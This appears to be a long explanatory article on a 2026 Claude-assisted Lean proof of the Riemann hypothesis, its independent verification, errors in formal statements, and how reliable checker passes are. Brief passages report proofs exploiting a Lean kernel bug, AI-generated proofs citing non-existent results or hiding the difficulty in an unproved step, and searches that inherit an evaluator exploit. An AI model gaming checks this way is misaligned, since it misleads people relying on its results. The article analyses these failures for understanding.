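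The positions of these zeros determine how evenly prime numbers are spread along the number line. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, predicts about 78,628 primes below a million. The actual number is 78,498, so the formula is off by 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for any *x* above 2,657 is less than √*x* × ln(*x*)/(8π), or about 550 when *x* is a million. A computer can check this limit for individual values of *x*, but it can't check every value.

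Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November. He put a four-page statement on his personal website without announcing it on social media, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He posted the proof itself as Lean code and published no conventional paper. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the proof's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 43 working years to read the code.

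The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and describe how primes are distributed by their remainder after division by a fixed number, for example how many end in 3 and how many end in 7. The proof does not cover other families of L-functions, as menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* notes.

### A search that a person directed

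Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. He says he steered the model towards promising ideas, which it then developed. This was not evolutionary search in the strict sense, which requires a population of candidates and an evaluator to score them.

The starting point was Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, the equation has at most ten solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but whole numbers have no derivative.

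In extracts from his statement published on the blog thezvi, Alpöge describes replacing the repeated zeros with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude worked out how long the chain should be. A sum over the numbers up to *X* needs about √*X* lifts, so a sum up to a million needs about 1,000. Alpöge dates the breakthrough to 15 November and the proof of the generalised hypothesis to the next day.

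He admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He took his account of them from a machine-written summary, and he says it "might make zero sense". His judgement is therefore weak evidence that the proof is correct, and he says the Lean code should settle any doubt.

People had good reasons to doubt the proof. A week earlier, forecasters had expected one in about 2035, according to thezvi. Four months earlier, Kumar's Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture was found to exploit a bug in the kernel. Anthropic had also just gone public, and Alpöge called the timing "horrible". Claude presumably compiled its code many times while writing it, so successful compilation was part of the search, not a held-out check. The checks other people ran after the release are better evidence, and they don't depend on Anthropic's word.

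### Four questions from before the release

On 12 November, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, published on his Xena Project blog a list of questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean" (Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*). Nine days later, the Lean and Mathlib communities used his list in a joint statement declaring "full confidence" in the proof, which the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026) reproduces in full. Because the list was public before the proof, the communities could not have chosen their criteria to suit the proof.

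1. **Is the formal statement correct?** Alpöge proved a statement called `RiemannHypothesis` that was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the project that produced it.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled the library without errors and obtained the same export file, which contains the raw proof.
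3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Volunteers wrote a short file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two tools, Comparator and the comparison function of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
4. **Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean?** Volunteers ran the export through Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers in different programming languages.

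Only the first question requires mathematical judgement, and experts had answered it before Alpöge's proof existed. Computers could do most of the checking for the other three, so the communities finished in a day, although Hindustan Times had expected it to take weeks. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has a 940-page manuscript on the same problem that he considers far from ready, according to thezvi. Because it is written conventionally, nobody can settle whether its argument works by running a program on it.

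### Results and run times from MIT

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his checks. The table combines accounts of the log from Head Topics, ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

| Check | Position on 22 November |
|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors |
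| Rebuilding the project on an isolated machine | Export identical to the original in all of its 61.5 billion bytes |
| Listing the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Comparing the five theorems with the intended statements | All five match |
| nanoda on the whole export | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche on the whole export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
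| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted every file |
| Lean's official kernel, file by file | Accepted every file |
| Lean's official kernel on the whole export | Still running |
| An end-to-end check | Still running |

Nanoda ran on 80 threads, according to Xataka, so its 28 minutes represent up to 37 hours of single-thread work. Lean4lean at first stopped on five files because it reached its step limit. These were not rejections, because the checker had neither found a mistake nor finished checking the proof. It accepted all five when Sutherland raised the limit.

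It is unclear whether the two remaining runs finished. The joint statement of 21 November already lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, so someone else may have completed such a run first, or the communities may have counted the file-by-file check. The difference between the two kinds of check is fairly small. A file-by-file check takes the results of earlier files as given, while a check of the whole export works through everything from the axioms, as Nanoda and con-leche had both done.

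ENTER.CO reports that nanoda and con-leche come with proofs of their own correctness, but the joint statement names con-leche and con-ron. The statement is more credible, partly because it comes from people who work on Lean. Nanoda also had one of the kernel bugs that Lean's developers fixed in September, which a checker with a valid correctness proof should not have had.

The correctness proofs for con-leche and con-ron are important here because ordinary checkers that agree could all be making the same mistake. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong was about zero. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and also found no errors.

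### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The original code was very untidy. Only one of its files contained any comments, according to IT之家. Volunteers started a project called rh-trim to map and shorten the proof, and found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the theory that the argument needs, much of which Mathlib lacked.

The volunteers removed everything that the main theorems did not use with an automatic tool, but the code shrank by only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Such a tool deletes a step only if nothing later depends on it. If a proof takes a thousand-step detour in which every step relies on the one before, the tool keeps all thousand, and removing them requires finding a shorter argument for the same result.

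On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a rewrite. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and the people suggested directions. One version has about 300,000 lines of code and extensive notes for human readers. The other has about 76,000 lines, not counting comments and blank lines. Sernau compares this with roughly 15 million lines in the original, so this version is about 200 times shorter.

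Sernau says he replaced definitions with their full contents, which turned the proof into one long, flat argument. He then looked for simplifications that the boundaries between files had hidden and repackaged the result. Some parts needed new arguments, including one that removed material connected with Vandiver's conjecture, another problem in number theory. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. The compact version takes one or two hours on a 12-core computer if Mathlib is already compiled.

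The rewrite needed checking from the beginning, because simplifying a proof can break it. Sernau's team ran it through Lean's kernel, Comparator, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron, and all five accepted it. On 26 November Rubinstein announced that he had finished checking the compact version and found no errors, and the results of Sutherland's checks were also favorable (Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026)).

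These results also make it less likely that the original proof passed only because of a bug in the checkers. If its 17 million lines contained a trick that exploited such a bug, the far shorter rewrite would have to contain the same trick or another one. The rewrite is not fully independent evidence, since the same company and model produced both proofs. A version by other people using another model would be better evidence. When Sernau's version appeared, one developer claimed to have rebuilt about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, but an incomplete proof doesn't establish the theorem.

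A person reading 200 lines an hour could finish the compact code in 380 hours, or about nine and a half working weeks. Reading it is now feasible, but Lean code leaves many steps for the computer to fill in, and a reader could follow every line without seeing why the argument works. When the rewrite came out, no mathematician had read all of it.

### The 250,000 pages

Alpöge's statement of 20 November also mentioned a machine-written English version of more than 250,000 pages, which he said was too unreadable to publish. Many news reports repeated the figure. On 23 November he wrote on X that it had been a joke and apologised for the confusion. He added in the same post that "the Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard.

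Some readers took this as an admission that the proof was faulty. Alpöge replied that he was not questioning the proof, which had passed verification days earlier (IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议*). Untidy code can contain a valid proof, and no checker had used the page count.

At least one later estimate relied on the joke's figure of 250,000 pages. IT之家 treated 14.7 million lines as equivalent to 250,000 pages and calculated that the compact version would come to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The estimate is unfounded because the 250,000 pages never existed.

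### Do proofs need readers?

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that people should not trust proofs that nobody reads. Their target was the plan to prove computer programs correct, but their reasoning applies just as well to a theorem with a 17-million-line proof:

1. Writing down a proof does not settle whether a theorem is true, because published proofs often contain mistakes.
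2. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem through what happens to its proof afterwards. Colleagues read it, discuss it, simplify it and use it in their own work, and mistakes tend to come to light along the way.
3. People do this only for proofs that they find interesting and can follow.
4. Formal proofs about programs are long and tedious, so nobody will treat them this way.
5. Such proofs therefore cannot earn the trust that mathematicians place in ordinary theorems.

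The point about mistakes is strong for proofs in prose but much weaker for proofs that have passed a kernel check, since none of the bugs found in 2026 is known to have invalidated an accepted theorem.

The Riemann proof shows that people can trust a proof without reading it. The Lean and Mathlib communities were fully confident in it within a day. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but stressed that no human understood it yet.

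De Millo and his co-authors could reply that people had still done a lot of reading. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement, and programmers had written rival kernels and spent the summer finding and fixing bugs in them. This is also a social process, but people examine a short statement and a small program instead of the proof. The work also accumulates, because each repair to a kernel benefits every proof it checks later, whereas refereeing one paper does little for the next.

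Reading proofs was never as thorough as their account suggests, either. In 2019 Buzzard said he believed that nobody, "alive or dead", knew every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians accepted it because senior figures in the field had said it was right (Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*). Most people who believe the Riemann proof also rely on others, since they have not run a checker themselves. But anyone with a suitable computer can repeat nanoda's check in an afternoon, whereas learning enough to referee the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes years.

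The claim that nobody would be interested in a long formal proof was also wrong, at least in this case. Within a week of the release, people had mapped the code, tried to trim it, rewritten it and begun to explain it. But the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. A proof that a compression program returns the original file will not attract many volunteers, and De Millo and his co-authors were writing about proofs of that kind. The lack of readers is a more serious problem for those proofs, because fewer people will notice if the formal statement leaves out something that users need.

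### What a checked proof leaves unexplained

Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, distinguished between believing the theorem and understanding it. He said that someone who works through a paper should end up with a deep understanding of why the result is true, which he did not yet have for the Riemann hypothesis. He thought a proof good enough for the computer would very probably satisfy him too, because the computer is "way pickier than I am", but he said he had to "do the work" (Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*).

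The theorem is useful even before anyone can explain why it is true. Mathematicians have proved many results by assuming the generalised hypothesis. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast way to test whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only under that assumption. The proof for Dirichlet L-functions means Miller's test no longer depends on an unproved assumption.

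Understanding the proof becomes more important when mathematicians want to extend it. Alpöge expects the method to prove a still broader version of the hypothesis, but the checkers examined only the theorems in the file. Mathematicians can't tell from a verdict of "valid" where the new ideas are among the millions of routine lines, or which of those ideas would work elsewhere. Alpöge suspects that the right proof should be simple, and that many hard steps are a sign that mathematicians have not found the right framework.

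A formal proof can add little for mathematicians, as an earlier formalisation shows. In September, Claude agents took eleven days to write a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard, who had been leading a human effort to formalise the theorem, compiled the code himself and said that we had learned nothing about mathematics from the result (The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*). Mathematicians already had Andrew Wiles's proof, so they believed the theorem and had an argument to study. The Riemann code gave them a new reason to believe the hypothesis, and they have to extract any explanation of why it is true from the code.

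Formal proofs can help with that. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, had doubts about one of his own theorems and asked the Lean community to check it. According to Lean, the team that checked it verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using the software as a guide. But the team had a human-written argument to start from, and Scholze could answer questions about it.

Rubinstein is trying to explain the Riemann proof with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. His second draft, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. Alpöge also says he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly. Referees will need to confirm that any such account describes the same argument as the Lean code, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper.

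Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, had argued before this proof appeared that without a verifier, "an AI said so" is not mathematics. He has an obvious interest in Lean, but his point is hard to dispute here, because even Alpöge could not vouch for Claude's part of the argument. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" about the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" because of AI's part in it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Terence Tao said on the day of the announcement that digesting the proof would take some time.

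### The Clay Institute's position

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, and on 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved. The rules are the same as for the Navier–Stokes prize, including the two-year wait after publication. The wait gives people time to read a proof and find its mistakes, much as De Millo and his co-authors described.

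Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called the announcement one of "historic significance" but said that the way to real understanding would be long and difficult. International Business Times reported in December that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize because, as Bridson put it, the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". Under those rules, the two-year period begins only with publication, so even if a journal had published a paper that month, the institute could not have awarded the prize before December 2028.

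## Whether the right thing was proved

A proof checker cannot determine whether a formal statement expresses the intended problem. When Alpöge's proof appeared, Hindustan Times noted that Lean "cannot confirm that the claim is the famous problem." A person has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. This takes far less reading than the proof would, but mistakes in the statement and definitions are common, and Lean does not detect them.

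### A conjecture that rounding makes trivial

In 1948, Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number *n* from 2 upwards, 4/*n* is the sum of three fractions with 1 on top. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Someone new to Lean might state the conjecture like this, where ℕ stands for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and ∃ means "there exist":

```lean
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
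    ∃ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c ∧
      4 / n = 1 / a + 1 / b + 1 / c
```

This looks right, but when Lean divides one natural number by another it rounds down to a whole number. It therefore takes 4/5 to be 0 and 1/2 to be 0, which leaves only three easy cases:

- If *n* is 2, then 4/*n* is 2. Choosing 1, 1 and 2 for *a*, *b* and *c* gives 1 + 1 + 0.
- If *n* is 3 or 4, then 4/*n* rounds down to 1. Choosing 1, 2 and 2 gives 1 + 0 + 0.
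- If *n* is 5 or more, then 4/*n* rounds down to 0. Choosing 2, 2 and 2 gives 0 + 0 + 0.

This is a valid proof of the formal statement, and every kernel would accept it. Comparator would accept it too if the challenge file contained the same mistake. But the proof has no bearing on the real conjecture. Writing `(4 / n : ℚ)` fixes the mistake by making Lean work with fractions.

Other mistakes are harmless. Suppose the repaired version leaves out the requirement that *a*, *b* and *c* be greater than 0. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so a sum of two fractions can now count as a sum of three. But 1/*b* always equals 1/(*b* + 1) + 1/(*b*(*b* + 1)), so any sum of two such fractions also equals a sum of three. The looser statement is therefore true exactly when the intended one is, though showing this takes some mathematics.

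A theorem can also be trivial because nothing satisfies its assumptions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a case from Google DeepMind's open-source library of the same name, which collects problems stated in Lean. A contributor wanted to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as *x*² + 3*x* + 5. The definition required every coefficient to be odd, but in Lean that includes the coefficients of *x*³, *x*⁴ and all higher powers, which are 0 in this example. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition, so any theorem that began "if all the coefficients of *f* are odd" was true whatever its conclusion. The corrected definition covers only the coefficients up to the highest power that appears in the polynomial.

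Rute warns that contradictory assumptions are easier to overlook when they are in declarations above the theorem, because the theorem itself looks fine.

### How people check a statement

Someone who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics has to review every contribution to *Formal Conjectures*. Contributors also write tests, which are small facts that should follow if a definition is right. An attempt to prove that *x* + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition immediately. Tests and general facts about definitions make up 2,752 of the collection's 7,559 statements.

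Like unit tests, these tests can miss errors outside the cases they check. Suppose someone defines the primes as 2, 3, 5, 7 and every larger number not divisible by any of them. The first 30 terms, up to 113, are correct, but the next is 121, which is not prime because it is 11 × 11.

Another method is to try to prove the statement false. The maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, on the whole collection, looking for proofs and disproofs. When they inspect the results, they mostly find mistakes in the statements. An unexpectedly easy proof is as much a reason to suspect a mistake as a disproof is.

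Sometimes the mistake was in the original problem. Erdős Problem 728 asks, roughly, for whole numbers *a* and *b* such that *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. It also requires *a* + *b* to exceed *n* by more than a multiple of log *n*. As written, the problem has a trivial answer for large *n*, because the two products are identical when *a* and *b* both equal *n*. The corrected version rules this answer out by also setting an upper limit on *a* + *b*.

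When a problem's wording is ambiguous, the person who posed it may be the best judge of what it means. The mathematician Ben Green included in a list of problems the question of whether two classes of functions are the same. A Google DeepMind agent settled the question for real-valued functions, but Green then told the researchers that he had meant complex-valued functions. The researchers found a possible counterexample to the version he intended, and the agent proved that it worked.

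### Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis

The statement that Alpöge proved is short:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. Lean does not round the ½ here, because the real part of *s* is a real number, not a natural number.

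The condition that *s* is not 1 deals with a convention like the one for division by zero. The zeta function has no value at 1, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input. If Mathlib's version returned 0 there, then 1 would count as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would be false without the condition. It actually returns about −0.98, so the condition is unnecessary, but including it saves readers from having to look up the value.

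The difficult part to check is `riemannZeta`. The familiar series works only when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and the hypothesis is about zeros elsewhere. Mathlib defines the full function indirectly, through several other functions. Readers don't need to follow that definition, because Mathlib also contains proofs that the function equals the series wherever the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable at every complex number except 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, these two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1. This is much stronger evidence than a list of correct values, which would not determine the function's other values.

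Specialists also had years to look for mistakes. In December 2025, Elliot Glazer wrote in the discussion Rute started that the statement "has been thoroughly scrutinized by now".

Sutherland made a further check after the release. According to Head Topics, he used Alpöge's theorem to derive other statements that are equivalent to the hypothesis. This is most useful when the other statement needs simpler definitions. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002, for example, that the hypothesis is equivalent to the following inequality for every whole number *n* from 1 upwards:

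σ(n) ≤ H + e^H × ln(H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

Here σ(*n*) is the sum of the numbers that divide *n*. For *n* = 12, σ(12) = 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.3. Someone who doubted Mathlib's definition of the zeta function could instead read a formal version of this inequality, which does not mention that function.

### Axiom Math's three axioms

Nine days after Alpöge released his proof, the company Axiom Math announced formal proofs of seven related theorems that extend his method to the Dedekind zeta functions of two large classes of number fields. A number field is the ordinary fractions enlarged with a solution of a polynomial equation, such as √2, and its Dedekind zeta function describes how the field's own primes are distributed. The company published a 73-page paper and about 1.33 million lines of Lean, according to *Гипотеза Римана*.

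Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, but Axiom Math's also assumes three theorems from earlier papers, which the company entered as axioms instead of proving them in Lean. The kernel therefore confirms only that the conclusions follow if those three formal statements are true, and specialists have to compare each one with the paper it came from.

A mistake in an axiom can do more damage than a mistake in the final theorem. Suppose it has been proved that *x* × (1/*x*) = 1 for every number except 0, and whoever enters this theorem as an axiom forgets the exception. Lean calculates 0 × (1/0) as 0, but under the axiom it is 1. This gives 0 = 1, a contradiction from which anything can be proved in Lean. The `#print axioms` command would list the faulty axiom by name but would not show that it was false. Even a correctly copied theorem can be unsafe to use as an axiom if its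 published proof was wrong, as with the gap in the proof of the quantum Stein's lemma.

Rute accepts that a proof may still need an axiom for an important earlier result that is too hard to verify in Lean, but says that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust". Axiom Math has done this before, describing a theorem about card shuffling as verified in Lean "assuming existing literature".

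When Axiom Math's extension was reported, independent experts had not yet fully reviewed it. If someone later proves the three assumed theorems in Lean, exactly as stated, those proofs can replace the axioms, and the other 1.33 million lines can stay as they are.

### How often formal statements are wrong

The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 faulty statements, which they sort by cause:

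| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The translator misrepresented the source | 140 | Leaving out a condition |
| The translator overlooked how Lean defines something | 103 | The polynomials with odd coefficients |
| The source left a convention unstated | 23 | A question meant only for large numbers |
| The problem changed as people repeated it | 15 | "At most" became "equal to" |
| The translator misread Lean's syntax | 9 | Misplaced brackets |
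| The source contained a mathematical mistake | 1 | Erdős Problem 728 |

In 252 of these cases, or 87%, the source was accurate and the mistake came from the translation into Lean.

Dividing 291 by 7,559 gives 3.8%, but this counts only mistakes that someone has found and corrected, so it is not the overall error rate. A random audit gives a better estimate. The maintainers checked 100 statements, drawn from everything except the open problems, and found that 14 did not have the intended meaning. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 22%, or higher if the auditors missed some errors.

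Most of the 14 would not have given anyone undeserved credit. Seven were still sound problems at least as hard as the intended ones, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than intended. But half of the sample was tests, textbook facts and similar material, so the rate may be different for research problems. It may well be worse for open problems, because nobody has yet written a proof that would reveal a mistake.

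A statement that people vetted in advance is useful when a surprising proof appears. OpenAI used the collection's version of the Navier–Stokes problem for its September proof, changing only technical details such as notation. The official problem lists four possible answers, and OpenAI's theorem establishes the two in which a flow breaks down under an outside force. The theorem therefore answers the prize question as officially posed, but it does not show that a flow can break down without such a force.

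### Nine Erdős problems out of 353

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on all 353 Erdős problems that then had formal statements in the collection. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. After each success, experts on the team checked that the formal statement matched the original problem.

Such checks are essential when a search covers many statements, because the search will tend to find the ones that are easy by accident. If 3% of the 353 statements were weaker than intended, the same rate as in the audit, that would be about 11 statements, more than the number of genuine solutions.

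The researchers name two problems, 125 and 741(i), in which the agent's proofs exposed a faulty formal statement. Their main text does not give a total. Both problems used the word "density" without saying which kind. The *natural density* of a set is the value that its share of the numbers up to *N* approaches as *N* grows, if there is such a value. The set of numbers that begin with the digit 1 has no natural density, because its share keeps rising and falling. It is 11% up to 999, 56% up to 1,999 and 11% again up to 9,999. The set does have a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9, so whether it has "positive density" depends on the definition. The formal statements of both problems used natural density. People changed one to lower density and the other to upper density, and the agent then solved both corrected versions, which are among the nine.

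The agent used evolutionary search. It kept a population of unfinished proofs, and several copies of a language model drew on them and added new ones. Lean can only accept or reject a proof, which provides little information to guide a search. A cheaper model therefore compared the unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and these comparisons gave each proof a rating like a chess player's.

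Some highly rated proofs moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the problem in slightly different words. Others relied on "established results" that did not exist. These proofs might have passed if a language model had been the final judge. Here they only wasted computing time, because the agent could not finish until Lean accepted a proof with no gaps.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also solved all nine problems without evolution, using a simpler agent with no shared population. The simpler agent cost two to five times as much as the evolutionary agent on two hard problems, but about half as much on most of the others. They compared the agents only on problems the evolutionary agent had already solved, so the results do not show how many of the 353 problems the simpler agent would have solved by itself.

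Later models have been tested on a smaller, deliberately difficult set of 68 Erdős problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, with a budget of $300 per problem, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two and four other models solved none.

Even a faithfully stated problem may already have been solved. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* set aside 100 open problems as a fixed test and have since reclassified 17 as solved, three of them because they found an earlier solution in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives a similar warning about another project, which reported 13 successes among 700 Erdős problems. Some of the 13 were existing solutions that the AI had located, so 13 out of 700 is not the rate at which it proved new results.

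### Automatic formalisation

Translating a proof into Lean is easier to automate safely than translating a statement, because the kernel can check every attempt at a proof. *Formal Conjectures* reports that, on the 100 audited statements, Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% when it had to answer in one go and 68% when it could run Lean and correct its mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna improved from 26.5% to 62% with the same change.

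Some systems can now formalise whole research papers. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes one that formalised seven main theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, leaving no gaps. An AI agent had found the argument for the main case in one of the papers, so machines supplied both the idea and the formal proof of that case. Aristotle, a commercial system, failed on both papers after tens of hours. The researchers gave LeanMarathon the seven target statements in a separate file, so the result is good evidence that a machine can formalise a long proof but little evidence about whether it can be trusted to state the theorem.

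In another experiment, Tsoukalas and colleagues did let a machine write the statements. Google's Gemini translated 492 open questions from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of number sequences. Before attempting a question, the agent had to prove that the formal definition produced the first few terms of the sequence. This check can catch a wrong definition of the sequence, but not a mistranslated question about it. People then reviewed the proofs and counted 44 of the questions as correctly stated, previously unproved and now solved.

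Newer models appear to do much better on the same 492 questions. In *OEIS Open* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of them, compared with 9% for the earlier agent. But the two figures may not be strictly comparable. The 9% excludes every result that failed the human review, while the 30% includes any proof or disproof that passes verification, so a faulty statement could add to the newer score unless someone had already removed it.

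### Bugs in verified software

Mathematicians can compare a formal statement with a problem that many people have studied for decades. Software rarely has such a well-established reference. A proof about a program also depends on the code and equipment around the program.

CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, comes with a proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested it along with other compilers. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs and looked for programs that gave different results when compiled by different compilers. They reported more than 325 bugs across all the compilers.

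CompCert's bugs were outside the part that the proof covered. Some were in the unverified code that first reads the source program. Another came from the formal description of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction containing a number that was too large, although the next tool in the chain rejected it. After CompCert's developers fixed these problems, testing that used about six years of processor time found no case in which the development version produced wrong code, a result that no other compiler in the study matched.

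*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that coordinate several computers. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk or the operating system. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. The study found none in the verified protocols themselves. In one system, the proof assumed that a message would never arrive twice, but the network software sometimes delivered duplicates.

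AI-written programs can fail in the same places, as the AI-converted zlib library did in 2026 when testing exposed a fault in Lean's runtime.

The theorem about that library also leaves out much of what a user wants. It guarantees only that decompressing the library's output returns the original data, so a program that copied its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it without making any file smaller. The theorem doesn't cover damaged files or files compressed by other programs either. A fuller specification could require the output to follow the published zlib format, but somebody would have to translate that format into Lean, and could make the same kinds of mistakes as when translating a mathematical problem. Ordinary tests can easily find some of these omissions. For example, compressing one page of text and comparing the file sizes would expose the program that only copies.

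## How confident to be in something nobody has read

How much a pass is worth depends on the check and also on what the search submits to it. Let *q* be the share of candidates that are correct, and let *e* be the false-pass rate. Assume for now that correct candidates always pass. Then a fraction *q* of all candidates are correct and pass, while a fraction *e*(1 − *q*) are wrong and pass anyway. The probability that a passing candidate is correct is therefore

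q / (q + e(1 − q)).

Suppose a search produces a million programs and 100 of them are correct, so *q* is 0.0001. If *e*, the fraction of wrong programs that pass the check, is 0.001, about 1,000 wrong programs pass along with the 100 correct ones, and only 9% of the passing programs are correct. If *e* is 0.000001, about one wrong program passes, and 99% of the passing programs are correct.

The weaker check is inadequate here because the search produces so many wrong programs. Among 10,000 wrong candidates, it is almost certain to pass at least one, while the stronger check has only a 1% chance of doing so. The weaker check would be good enough for a programmer whose work is right nine times in ten, because 99.99% of her passing programs would be correct. If the task is impossible, such as proving a false conjecture, *q* is zero and every candidate that passes is wrong.

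Correct candidates sometimes fail the tests. If only a share *s* of them pass, the probability that a passing candidate is correct is *sq*/(*sq* + *e*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the share of candidates that are correct and *e* is the share of incorrect ones that pass. For one programming problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra tests cut the false-pass rate *e* from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also cut *s* from 100% to 80.52%. If one candidate in ten is correct, the extra tests raise the chance that a passing candidate is correct from 35% to 75%. They are worth having, since a search that rejects a correct solution can usually generate another.

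### More attempts don't make a pass more reliable

A developer can have a language model write programs until one passes the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that repeated attempts cannot lower the probability that a passing program is wrong. If 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, no number of attempts will let it match a strong model that is right 90% of the time on its first attempt.

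The researchers tested this on two sets of simple Python tasks. When a model's program passed a task's ordinary tests, they ran a much larger set of hidden tests on it. Programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their failure rates are out of date, but the limit follows from the formula and applies to any model.

Hard problems tend to need the longest searches. Suppose *e*, the share of wrong attempts that pass, is 5%. If half of a model's attempts at an easy problem are correct, a passing attempt is correct 95% of the time. On a hard problem, where one attempt in 100 is correct, a passing attempt is correct only 17% of the time. The easy problem will probably yield a pass within a few attempts, so a pass that took 50 attempts deserves more suspicion.

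Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm done by wrong programs. Suppose a correct program has a value of 1 and a wrong one has a value of -4. Using a program that passes the tests is then worthwhile only if the chance that it is correct is above 4/(1 + 4), or 80%. With values like these, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when the compute used for the attempts was not counted, and for some weak models it was zero.

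They treat proof checkers as an exception, with a false-pass rate of zero. The kernel bugs of 2026 show that the rate is not exactly zero, but wrong programs routinely pass unit tests, and no comparable record of those errors exists.

### When the search learns from the check

The formula also assumes that *e* stays constant during the search, but evolution can raise it quickly. Suppose one wrong program in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator. If 300 of the next 1,000 programs inherit the exploit, *e* rises from 0.001 to at least 0.3. With *q* at 0.0001, the chance that a passing program is correct falls from 9% to 0.03%.

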